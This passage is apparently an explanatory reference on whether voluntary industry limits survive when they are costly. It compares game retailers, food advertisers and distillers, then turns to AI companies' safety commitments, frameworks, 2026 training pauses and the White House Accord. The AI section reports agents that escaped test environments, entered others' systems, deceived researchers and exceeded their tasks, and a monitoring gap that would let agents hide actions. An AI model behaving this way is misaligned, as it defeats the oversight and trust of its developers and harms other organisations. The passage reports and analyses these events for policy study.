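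The cost of limiting advertising probably varied widely between countries. Nestlé and Wyeth together had about 67 per cent of the formula market in the Philippines, and Nestlé had 64 per cent in Nigeria. A company that already sells two-thirds of the formula has relatively few customers left to win through advertising. It may even gain where the law stops everyone from advertising, because new competitors can't promote their brands to parents. In Thailand, Nestlé had 29 per cent and Danone 31, and there was no national law in early 2017, so either company could have lost far more by limiting its advertising if the other had not.

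This may be why Nestlé asked governments to make the index's criteria a legal minimum. Such a law would have held its rivals to the limits Nestlé had already accepted, which are weaker than the WHO code's.

Nestlé's purchase of Wyeth could provide an estimate of the sales lost to the marketing policy. Nestlé bought the business in late 2012 and had to bring it under the policy by the end of March 2014. A researcher with sales data could compare the change in Wyeth's market share in higher-risk countries, where the policy was stricter, with the change in lower-risk ones. If its share fell from 20 to 17 per cent in higher-risk countries and from 20 to 19 per cent in lower-risk ones, the difference-in-differences estimate would be (17 − 20) − (19 − 20) = −2 percentage points. Wyeth's share in the poorer, higher-risk countries may have changed for other reasons, such as new local brands, so the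 researcher should also check that its share had been moving in parallel in the two groups before Nestlé bought it.

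## Whether limits last when they cost sales: games, food and spirits

Nobody knows how many sales the formula makers gave up, so their record can't show how large a loss a voluntary limit can survive. Three other voluntary limits had different results. American shops largely stopped selling violent video games to children. Food companies kept their promises about advertising to children, but children still saw adverts for sugary food. American distillers kept their adverts off radio and television for about half a century, until one company broke the ban and the rest dropped it within months.

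### Children who tried to buy violent games

The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which the American game industry set up in 1994, rates games by age. An M rating means a game may suit people aged 17 and over. Federal law lets shops sell M-rated games to younger children, but many large chains promised not to. Cinemas made a similar promise about R-rated films, and record companies put a parental advisory label on explicit music.

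The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, ran eight rounds of tests on shops and cinemas between 2000 and 2012, sending children aged 13 to 16 to try to buy these products without a parent. In 2003 alone, it tested 899 shops and cinemas in 39 states. The visits resembled the backchecks in Gujarat because the cashiers didn't know the children were test buyers.

The table shows the percentage of children who managed to buy. For 2008 the FTC described the DVD and music results only as "roughly half", so those two figures come from adding up its results for each chain.

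| Round | M-rated games | R-rated cinema tickets | R-rated DVDs | Labelled music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 85 | 46 | Not tested | 85 |
| 2001 | 78 | 48 | Not tested | 90 |
| 2003 | 69 | 36 | 81 | 83 |
| 2006 | 42 | 39 | 71 | 76 |
| 2008 | 20 | 35 | 47 | 56 |
| 2009 | 20 | 28 | 54 | 72 |
| 2010–11 | 13 | 33 | 38 | 64 |
| 2012 | 13 | 24 | 30 | 47 |

Game shops were at first no better than music shops at refusing sales to children, but they ended up far better. The Parents Television Council, a campaign group that distrusted the industry, also found an improvement. In 2010 it sent children on 109 shop visits, and they were able to buy an M-rated game on 21 of those visits, or 19 per cent, according to Graft (2010). The group called this "abysmal", but its own figure two years earlier had been about 35 per cent.

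### Why game shops improved most

The FTC published results for large chains by name, so a careless chain risked its reputation. The FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2009) reported that Toys "R" Us had sold M-rated games to 44 per cent of test buyers, a far higher share than its main rivals. In the next round, the chain sold to only 10 per cent. Part of that improvement may have been chance, since the later figure comes from only 31 visits.

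But the FTC also named chains that sold films and music to children, so publicity alone can't explain why games improved most. The same shop was often much stricter about games than about films or music. According to the FTC's *Undercover Shoppers Find It Increasingly Difficult for Children to Buy M-Rated Games* (2008), Best Buy sold games to 20 per cent of test buyers, music to 53 per cent and R-rated DVDs to 62 per cent. In 2012 the FTC found that Target refused all 37 children who tried to buy a game but sold R-rated DVDs to 51 per cent. Target could clearly get cashiers to check ages, but hadn't managed it for films.

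One difference was that legislators kept threatening the game shops. In the early 2000s, senators wrote to 34 retailers about their sales to children and praised Wal-Mart, Target and Sears by name (GameSpot's *US senators send letter to video game retailers*). In December 2003, the retailers' trade body announced that its members would check buyers' ages by the following Christmas. It claimed that its members made about 85 per cent of US game sales. New members would have to accept the checks (GamesIndustry.biz's *US game retailers plan tougher rating enforcement*). A year later, the trade body cited the checks when responding to a proposed Illinois law (Cole 2004, *IEMA Comments on Government Meddling*).

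In November 2005, Senators Hillary Clinton and Joe Lieberman introduced a bill to put federal controls on game sales (Maragos 2005, *IEMA Reacts to Family Entertainment Protection Act*). Seven months later, chains with about 80 per cent of game sales agreed to train their staff, accept twice-yearly visits from the ESRB's own test buyers, and let parents return games sold in breach of the policy. Three senators joined the launch, according to ESRB (2006).

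The share of children who could buy games had already fallen from 69 to 42 per cent before the industry's twice-yearly audits began, so the audits can explain only the later fall. The age checks are a more plausible cause of the earlier fall. In the 2006 round, the FTC found that national sellers, the kind of shop the trade body mostly represented, sold games to 35 per cent of test buyers, while regional and local sellers sold to 63 per cent, only slightly below the 2003 average of 69 per cent for all shops. Without separate figures for 2003, it is unclear how much of the gap between the two groups already existed.

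The music label also gave cashiers less to enforce, because it warned of explicit content but gave no minimum age for buyers. The FTC reported in 2001 that the record companies therefore saw nothing inconsistent in advertising labelled music to all ages.

The game shops' limit probably cost them few sales, because a child who is refused a game can come back with a parent, who may buy it anyway. In the condition L < p × S + R from the start of this reference, L was therefore small. Test buyers raised p, the chance of discovery, and publishing the results by name raised S, the penalty. The threat of a law that would bind every shop added to R, each chain's own stake in the industry's good name.

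That threat weakened in June 2011, when the US Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent games to minors because it violated freedom of speech. About a year later, the FTC's last round found the same 13 per cent rate of sales to children as before, which suggests that the threat was not the only thing keeping shops strict. *UPDATE Fall 2019* (Jay, 2019) reports that the ESRB's test buyers found shops following their policy 86 per cent of the time in autumn 2019. This is the industry's own figure and covers only five member companies, but it is close to the FTC's last result. Once a chain has trained its cashiers and programmed its tills, changing the policy may cost more than keeping it.

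### When the tests stopped and sales moved online

The 2012 round seems to have been the last. Campaigners later asked the FTC to reopen its investigation, complaining that it hadn't looked into the subject for more than ten years (Eggerton, in *Groups Say Streamers Are Still Marketing Violence to Kids*). The ESRB still tells parents that, according to the FTC, shops turn away 87 per cent of children who try to buy M-rated games. That figure is for shops in 2012, and many children now download their games.

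As early as 2009, the FTC tried to buy M-rated games from six retailers' websites with gift cards, which a child could buy with cash, and all six let the purchase go through. Three asked buyers to confirm they were old enough, but a child could lie. Four of the six, Best Buy, GameStop, Target and Wal-Mart, had promised in 2006 to be strict about such sales in their shops.

The ESRB audits its members' websites to check that they display the right rating, which they did 96 per cent of the time in autumn 2019. A child can see an accurate M rating and still buy the game, so this audit can't replace the FTC's test. Nobody appears to have repeated that test online on a similar scale, and the share of children who could buy an M-rated download today is unknown.

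University of Sydney (2025) researchers found incorrect Australian age ratings on 20 per cent of the top 100 mobile games in Apple's App Store and 48 per cent of those on Google Play. Australia sets its own rules for games with gambling or paid random prizes, so these figures don't measure compliance with the American code. But they do show that a shop's age limit can fail because a game's rating is wrong, even if the shop checks buyers' ages.

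Online age checks may also have a higher L than a shop assistant's glance at a teenager, because adults have to prove their age too, and some will give up or worry about handing over an identity document. Australia and Britain now require such checks by law. But *Australians must now prove their age to buy R18+ games* (Prescott, 2026) reports that in early 2026 Microsoft's Xbox store asked for proof of age in Australia, while Steam and PlayStation hadn't introduced stricter checks there.

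### Food companies that kept their word

In 2006 large American food companies started the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative. Its members promise that, in programmes aimed at children, they will advertise only foods that meet its nutrition rules. Some, including Mars and Hershey, promise not to advertise in these programmes at all. Food companies in Europe made a similar promise, the EU Pledge, in 2007 and hired outside firms to monitor it. These firms have usually reported about 98 per cent compliance on television.

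Independent researchers confirm that American members mostly keep their promises. In *Are U.S. food and beverage companies now advertising healthy products to children*, Jensen, Fleming-Milici and Harris (2023) counted the adverts that children saw on children's channels in 2021 and found that 99.8 per cent of those from members were for brands on the programme's list of approved products. The data didn't always identify the exact product, so a few adverts may have been for unapproved versions of an approved brand.

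But researchers who measure the advertising children see reach a much less favourable conclusion. A 2013 review by Galbraith-Emami and Lobstein found that industry-sponsored reports showed very high compliance, while peer-reviewed studies found that children in several countries still saw a great deal of advertising for unhealthy food. Some studies in a 2022 review by Boyland, McGale and colleagues, *Systematic review of the effect of policies to restrict the marketing*, including one of the EU Pledge, found that members of voluntary programmes advertised more to children than non-members did. Members tend to be large companies with large advertising budgets, so this doesn't mean that joining made them advertise more.

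Both sets of findings can be correct because the promises define "aimed at children" and "acceptable food" so narrowly.

For years, the American rules defined a children's programme as one where children aged 2 to 11 made up at least 35 per cent of the audience. The EU Pledge's threshold started at 50 per cent and later came down to 35.

| | Viewers | Children watching | Children's share | Does the promise apply? |
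|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon | 400,000 | 200,000 | 50% | Yes |
| Family talent show | 8,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 12.5% | No |

A company that moves its sweet adverts from a cartoon to a talent show can reach five times as many children and still comply, because children make up a smaller share of the talent show's audience. An auditor who checks only the cartoon will find nothing wrong. The FTC noticed the same problem with films in 2001, when some studios promised not to advertise R-rated films where young people made up 35 per cent or more of the audience, which still let them advertise on the programmes with the most teenage viewers.

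In *Trends in Children's Exposure to Food and Beverage Advertising on Television*, Powell, Leider and colleagues (2024) measured how much advertising the food companies' definition leaves out. In 2022 an American child aged 6 to 11 saw an average of 1,046 television adverts for food, drink or restaurants. Only 52 of them, about 5 per cent, were in programmes that met the 35 per cent test. The initiative has since lowered its threshold to 30 per cent, but even a 20 per cent threshold would have covered only 18 per cent of these adverts.

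The nutrition rules leave a similar gap. Jensen and colleagues scored foods from 0 to 100 using the British government's method, under which a food scoring 62 or lower can't be advertised to children. The median food on the American programme's approved list scored 68, but when foods were weighted by how often children saw them advertised, the median was 46. Companies had put many healthy foods on the list but mostly advertised the others. Yogurts made up 53 per cent of the approved foods but 2 per cent of members' food adverts that children saw. Cereals made up 13 per cent of the list and 62 per cent of the adverts, and the typical approved cereal was about 31 per cent sugar by weight.

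### What the food promises may have achieved

Powell and colleagues found that children aged 6 to 11 saw 78.5 per cent fewer food adverts on television in 2022 than in 2013. Much of this fall probably happened because children stopped watching ordinary television, which would have reduced the number of adverts they saw even if the industry had promised nothing.

The strongest case for the programme comes from comparing its members with non-members. Over the period, the number of members' adverts seen per child fell by 83.9 per cent, from 2,868 to 462, while the number from non-members fell by 70.7 per cent. If members' adverts had fallen only as fast as non-members', each child would have seen about 2,868 × (1 − 0.707) = 840 of them in 2022, which is 378 more than the actual figure, or roughly one more a day.

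That is an upper estimate of how much the promise helped over those years, and the true effect was probably smaller. Most of the non-members' adverts were for restaurants, which may have had their own reasons to stay on television. Members may also have moved advertising money to websites and video apps faster than restaurants did, in which case children saw their adverts there instead. The nutrition of the products members advertised did improve. On children's programmes, the share of members' adverts that were for products high in fat, sugar or salt fell from more than 90 per cent in 2013 to about 51 per cent in 2022.

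Companies outside the programme also replaced some of the adverts that members withdrew. In 2021 children saw an average of 30 adverts for sweets on children's channels, almost all from non-members. Mars and Hershey may therefore have lost some sales to competitors while children still saw adverts for sweets.

The food companies kept L low by writing a rule that still let them advertise sugary cereals to children and advertise almost anything during family programmes. Television adverts are public, so p was close to 1, but this made little difference because the rule allowed the advertising that would have been costly to give up. R probably explains why the rules tightened at all. In 2011 four federal agencies proposed stricter nutrition guidelines for advertising to children, and that July the industry announced its own common nutrition criteria. Congress then blocked the agencies' proposal,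 but the industry kept its criteria.

Powell and colleagues recommend rules based on the time of day, which would cover talent shows as well as cartoons. Britain adopted such a rule in January 2026, when it banned television adverts for less healthy food before 9 p.m. It also banned paid online adverts for such food at any time.

### The distillers' long silence

In 1936, American distillers voluntarily agreed not to advertise spirits on radio, and in 1948 they extended the ban to television. The ban had no outside audit and didn't need one, because broadcast adverts are public. It lasted until 1996, longer than most of the audited codes described so far have existed.

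At first the distillers had a strong reason to be careful. Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol, had ended only in 1933, and carelessness might have brought part of it back. R was therefore large for every company.

The ban may also have saved the distillers money. If one whisky maker's advertising mostly takes customers from another, a company that stays off television loses little as long as its rivals stay off too, and none of them has to pay for commercials. L could then be close to zero or even negative. This holds only while the main competitors are part of the agreement.

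The distillers' ban on television advertising did not cover beer and wine makers, who advertised there throughout. Americans' consumption of spirits per person fell by more than a third between 1980 and the mid-1990s, while beer consumption fell much less. Health worries and higher taxes on spirits could explain part of the difference, but the distillers could reasonably think they were losing customers by staying off television. Seagram, one of the largest distillers, also argued that the ban was unfair, since a standard serving of beer, wine or spirits contains about the same amount of alcohol.

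In June 1996 a television station in Corpus Christi, Texas, broadcast a Seagram commercial for Crown Royal whisky, breaking the spirits industry's voluntary ban on television advertising. The trade association could do very little about it. It couldn't fine Seagram, and expelling the company would have meant losing a major member without taking the advert off the air. Seagram faced almost no penalty, so knowing it would be caught didn't deter it.

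Seagram's advert also changed the calculation for every other distiller. Each could now lose customers to a rival spirit as well as to beer, which raised L. R fell, because the public would see whisky on television whether or not the next company held back. A distiller that thought the ban worth keeping in May could reasonably want to drop it by the autumn. In November the association's members voted to end it, and President Clinton criticised them.

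The main television networks still didn't carry spirits adverts for years, because they had their own policies against them. NBC agreed to take the adverts in December 2001 but dropped the plan the following March, after protests from members of Congress and health groups. Networks are more vulnerable to pressure from Washington than distillers are, because their stations need government licences. The adverts spread first on local stations and cable channels, which were more willing to take them.

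According to the distillers' association, spirits rose from about 29 per cent of US alcohol revenue in 2000 to about 42 per cent in 2022. New brands and a fashion for cocktails contributed, and television advertising may have too, but nobody has separated these causes well enough to estimate how many sales the ban had prevented.

### What three contrasting cases can show

This section uses these three cases because they ended differently, so they can't show how often voluntary limits last. A different selection could have included three limits that held or three that collapsed.

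These three cases are still enough to disprove some general claims. The distillers' ban survived for decades without an auditor, so a limit doesn't always need one. The food promises show that companies can comply almost perfectly with a limit that doesn't achieve its purpose. The game shops show that firms can keep a voluntary limit after the threat of a law recedes, though only where the limit seems to have cost them little. None of the cases shows companies knowingly giving up large sales for many years.

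Three cases are too few to show which part of the condition mattered most, because games, food and spirits differ in the cost of the limit, the chance of discovery, the penalty and the fear of new laws. The condition is also easy to fit to an outcome afterwards, because nobody measured L, S or R at the time. If the distillers had kept their ban in 1996, one could easily have said that R must still have been large.

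For a fairer test, researchers could select limits without knowing how they ended, by drawing a random sample from a list such as the 500 or more Australian schemes mentioned at the start of this reference. They could then use documents from the time to estimate what each limit cost its members, and see which limits survived. They would also have to check whether members had quietly rewritten the rule, because a limit that no longer restricts anything can last indefinitely.

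## What AI companies promised and what they did when it was costly

AI companies began making safety promises to governments only in 2023, so it is too early to say whether these will last as long as the distillers' ban did. But companies have already rewritten some of them, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work they had planned. This section goes through the record by date to separate what each company promised from what it did and what anyone checked.

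### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, bring in outside testers, share what they learned about risks, and publish what their models could and couldn't do. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model. The remaining commitments covered rewards for people who report flaws, marks that identify AI-generated content, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change.

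The White House created no way to monitor these commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if its publications showed that the answer was yes.

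The 16 companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. A careful company may say little about its security to avoid helping thieves, and Meta released the weights of many of its models, so it had fewer to guard. Scores could also be too high, because nobody checked whether the companies did what their documents described. Some questions were also easy to satisfy, such as whether a company "advances AI safety research", for which publishing a few papers would probably be enough.

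A company could get a perfect score by doing only what it would have done without the commitments. OpenAI, for example, had hired outside testers for GPT-4 before it promised the White House that it would use them. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report, perhaps six months after signing, what they did about each commitment and whether they did anything they wouldn't have done otherwise.

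The wording also left a gap like the one in the food companies' definition of a children's programme. The July commitments covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company slightly behind the leader promised nothing about its next model. The September version included these companies by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best.

### A promise to hold back a model

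In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI made a promise that could cost them much more than the 2023 commitments, none of which required a company to give up a product. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, as published by the British government, each company would say how much risk it considered intolerable and wouldn't develop or release a model it couldn't keep below that level. Before the next summit in February 2025, it would also publish a safety framework, its own rules for what it will do when its models reach dangerous capabilities.

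METR counted 12 companies with a published framework by March 2025, some of which were not among the original 16. xAI had published only a draft, and it missed its own May deadline for the final version, which came out in August.

Although Google had a framework, 60 British parliamentarians accused it in August 2025 of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about testing, TIME reported. Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that March and published the first safety document on it about three weeks later. The company replied that it was keeping its commitments, and no official body had the job of deciding who was right.

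It is harder to judge whether any company kept the main promise, to hold back a model if its risk passes a set level, because each company chooses the level and runs the tests itself. If a company releases every model it trains, none may have been too dangerous, or the company may have set the level too high.

### How the frameworks changed

Anthropic published the first well-known framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. Both worked roughly the same way. The company listed abilities that could do great harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and tested new models for them. If a model crossed a threshold, the company had to put stronger safeguards in place before going further. OpenAI now uses two main thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that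 reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety policy allowing it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, say publicly that it is making an adjustment, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

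One reasonable argument for the clause is that if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, OpenAI loses customers by refusing the same request and makes the public only slightly safer. But the clause applies when one company breaks ranks, which is how the distillers' ban ended. If several companies had such a clause, one careless release could lead all of them to loosen their rules in turn, each staying a little stricter than the last company to do so. The duty to announce an adjustment should at least let outsiders see this happening.

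Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped this pledge in a new version on 24 February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, both from that month. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

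Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company might not make anyone safer. If careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic also said that its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had become more interested in growth than in safety rules, and that a company probably couldn't meet the strictest security requirements alone. It replaced the pledge with published safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

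The argument about pace may well be right. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023, and a promise to pause is most useful when pausing is expensive. A company with a long lead loses few sales by waiting, so its L is small in the condition L < p × S + R. The new policy therefore keeps the promise for a company with a long lead, when pausing costs least. Critics can fairly call this a retreat, though Anthropic at least announced it. A company that quietly raised its thresholds could have gained the same freedom with less criticism.

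### What the companies stopped in 2026

By the summer of 2026, AI agents from several companies had escaped test environments or entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic then stopped some of their work, much of it reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from rewards.

| What the company stopped | When | Has it ended? |
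|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: RL on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Yes |
| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | On hold by 18 August | Yes, on 28 August |
| Anthropic: riskier RL and outside cybersecurity tests | Announced on 31 August | The RL pause lasted several weeks; the rest is unclear |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | From about 20 September | Yes, on 1 October |
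| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Late September | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, on 17 November |

OpenAI's slowing of its Astra model earlier in August is the best evidence that a framework can change what a company does. On 6 August OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed Astra's development, as its Preparedness Framework required until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said this might be the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

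The slowdown was short. OpenAI had said from the start that it would eventually release Astra, and it began the release on 3 September, less than four weeks after the announcement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that the large RL run restarted after new safety and security requirements were in place, while some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

Much of OpenAI's work also continued during the pauses. In August it kept training and testing on a smaller scale and kept developing products for customers, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The September pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During that pause OpenAI launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna. A company can pause training of future models for a week or two without taking anything off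 the market.

Stopping outside tests, as Anthropic did, makes sense if the tests themselves could harm somebody, but it also leaves outsiders knowing less about what the models can do.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that tightening its research security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no total, but it estimated that its new monitoring software, which watches models for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards, uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models themselves. That may be a more convincing sacrifice than the pauses, because OpenAI has to keep paying for it after training resumes. It also suggests how much the company had left undone, since its earlier monitoring hadn't covered every training run in which models used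 tools.

The loss from shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is easier to put a rough range on. If OpenAI had released the model in October, customers would have had it between 17 and 47 days before they got GPT-6.2. The Business Times reported in August that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year. In late September Axios put the figure near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. Suppose the higher figure is right and the new model would have raised revenue by 1 per cent, or $700 million a year. The delay then cost

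$700 million × 17 / 365 ≈ $33 million

at the least, and about $90 million for the full 47 days. If the model would have raised revenue by 10 per cent, the range is $330 million to $900 million. Even $900 million is only about 1.3 per cent of a year's revenue.

These sums leave out customers who switched to a rival and stayed there. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as "locked in a heated battle" for business customers, so that risk was real. The rise in revenue doesn't show that the pauses cost no sales, because revenue might have risen faster without them. A delay in training may also reduce sales only months later, when the next model is late.

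But OpenAI might have lost money by releasing GPT-6.1. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model didn't follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI told Bloomberg that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". Businesses don't want an assistant that opens files without permission, so shelving the model was like an aircraft maker fixing a fault that would frighten passengers. A harder test would be a model that customers like but that mostly endangers other people, such as one that does everything its user asks, including planning a cyberattack.

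### Caution or damage control

People who trust the companies can point out that OpenAI gave up weeks of training and a planned product during an intense race, though it had private reasons for some of this. Outsiders couldn't have known how GPT-6.1 behaved in internal tests, so OpenAI could probably have released it without immediate criticism. Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training six months after dropping its pledge to pause, which suggests that a company may hold back even when it hasn't promised to.

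Sceptics can reply that most of the pauses came after incidents the public already knew about, when legislators and customers were demanding a response. The companies also decided for themselves what to stop and when to start again. These pauses can't show what either company would do if a safeguard took a year to build, or if a rival took its customers in the meantime.

Both accounts are probably partly right. The slowdown of Astra and the shelving of GPT-6.1 are hard to explain as publicity alone. The 11-day pause in September, however, cost little and addressed a problem that OpenAI had to fix anyway. With so few cases and no published estimate of what each cost, it isn't possible to say how much weight the companies gave to safety and how much to their reputation.

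Most of what outsiders know about the pauses comes from the companies. But METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI models, examined OpenAI's systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after OpenAI resumed training (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

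Checking that a company has paused training should be fairly easy. Large training runs use thousands of chips for weeks, so an outsider with access to the company's records could see whether a run had stopped and what the chips did instead. Checking whether the reason for the pause has gone away is much harder. The company would have to write down its conditions for resuming at the start of the pause, and let someone else decide whether they have been met.

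Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August, less than two weeks after the Astra slowdown, that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI said it wanted the new version to cover training as well as release. That would be an improvement, since a model can do damage before it is released. But the rewrite could also remove the threshold that slowed Astra, so outsiders should compare the two versions line by line.

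### The Accord of September 2026

President Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had made the 2023 commitments, did not sign. In June, Trump had ordered a voluntary system under which officials could examine the most capable models before release, according to Crowell & Moring.

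The companies agreed to what the Accord calls four layers of controls and audits:

- Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking.
- An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are working.
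- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor and makes sure problems get fixed.

The 2023 commitments called for outside tests of models. The Accord makes an important improvement by also calling for an outside check on how the company controls its models. It assigns duties to named groups of people, which makes it easier to find out who failed.

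However, the four layers don't commit a company to delay or withhold a model, which the Seoul commitments did, at least in principle. A company could find a serious fault and release the model while working on a repair, without breaking the Accord. The Accord may therefore cost companies very little in sales, and their willingness to sign it doesn't show that they would accept a limit that costs more.

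According to the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, the Accord also lacks penalties, government certification, supervision by a federal agency, a named auditor, and a detailed standard for what an auditor must test. Trump called it "morally binding" and, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, said the companies understood they had to police themselves.

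The lack of a common test matters because each company decides what its controls are meant to do. In the version of the text printed in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the outside auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended". If one company wants its monitoring to catch 99 per cent of attempts to hack another system, a second wants to catch 60 per cent, and each reaches its own target, an honest auditor has to pass both. The chemical industry's auditors had much the same problem.

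The companies agreed to meet regularly and set standards, and they could use those meetings to keep careful companies from losing sales to rivals. But competitors who agree on how to develop a product risk breaking antitrust law. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies, alleging that they coordinated to slow development. A joint standard for testing safeguards is probably easier to defend in court than an agreement to delay model releases, but a delay would do more to protect a careful company's sales because its rivals would have to wait too.

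### The dates set in December

On 4 October Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the government's work on AI. Its members met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on some dates for the Accord, as Reuters (2026) reported from a White House statement. SpaceX, which owns xAI, took part.

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
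| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates make the Accord easier to check, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But they only cover setting up a process, so a company can meet all of them without making a model safer.

The order of the deadlines is also awkward. Companies must hire an auditor a month before they need any minimum standards, so the auditor could start work without knowing what the company must achieve. Board committees may then meet to review compliance on the day the standards appear. That would be harmless if the January meetings were only a start, but the announced schedule has no date for finishing an audit or publishing a result.

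### The auditors named so far

Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consulting firm, for outside safety evaluations in September, before signing the Accord. *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* (Chen, 2026) describes this as the first step in Dario Amodei's plan to slow AI development. Accenture has the staff for a big audit, but it is also Anthropic's business partner. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to sell services built on Anthropic's models, and said about 30,000 Accenture employees would be trained to use them. Accenture could therefore lose much more than its audit fee by displeasing Anthropic.

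OpenAI has signed agreements with four organisations, which will have access to some of the same internal material as its own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI says the work supports its commitments under the Accord.

- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest RL run.
- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
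- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how models behave after training.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training to help find and fix faults.

Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to auditing because it is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish its findings. Dividing the work among specialists makes sense when no single organisation can test everything. But none of the four is responsible for judging OpenAI's controls as a whole, so a weakness outside all four assignments could go unnoticed.

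California's lawsuit against OpenAI also gives the company a stronger reason than the Accord to let in outside auditors because, unlike the Accord, it could end in an order that OpenAI has to obey. The state alleges 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety, though a court hasn't tested those claims.

METR's assessment may be the most useful of the four. If OpenAI's largest RL run is the one it held back in August, METR could examine whether the safeguards OpenAI added before restarting it are effective.

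## How the conditions of frontier AI compare with these industries

The Accord has much the same parts as the programmes that nuclear utilities and chemical companies set up. Those two programmes had different results, so an industry's circumstances probably matter at least as much as the design of its programme. The table compares frontier AI with four other industries on eight conditions that should help self-regulation last. The entries are judgements, and those for AI describe late 2026.

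| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Infant formula | Game shops | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | Yes | No | A few large makers and many local ones | A few chains make most sales | Yes |
| Few rivals outside the programme | Yes, apart from start-ups | No | No | Mostly | No |
| Shared reputation | Strong | Strong after Bhopal, then weaker | Weak | Moderate | Strong with legislators, weak with customers |
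| Failures that outsiders can see | Accidents, but not plant grades | Accidents and reported emissions | Adverts, but not gifts in clinics | Yes, through test buyers | Attacks on others, but not most faults in training |
| Stable standard to audit against | Yes | Stable but vague | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safety also raises profit | Often | For explosions more than fumes | No | No, but it costs little | For everyday faults, not rare disasters |
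| Insurer or customer who can punish | Yes, a joint insurer | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
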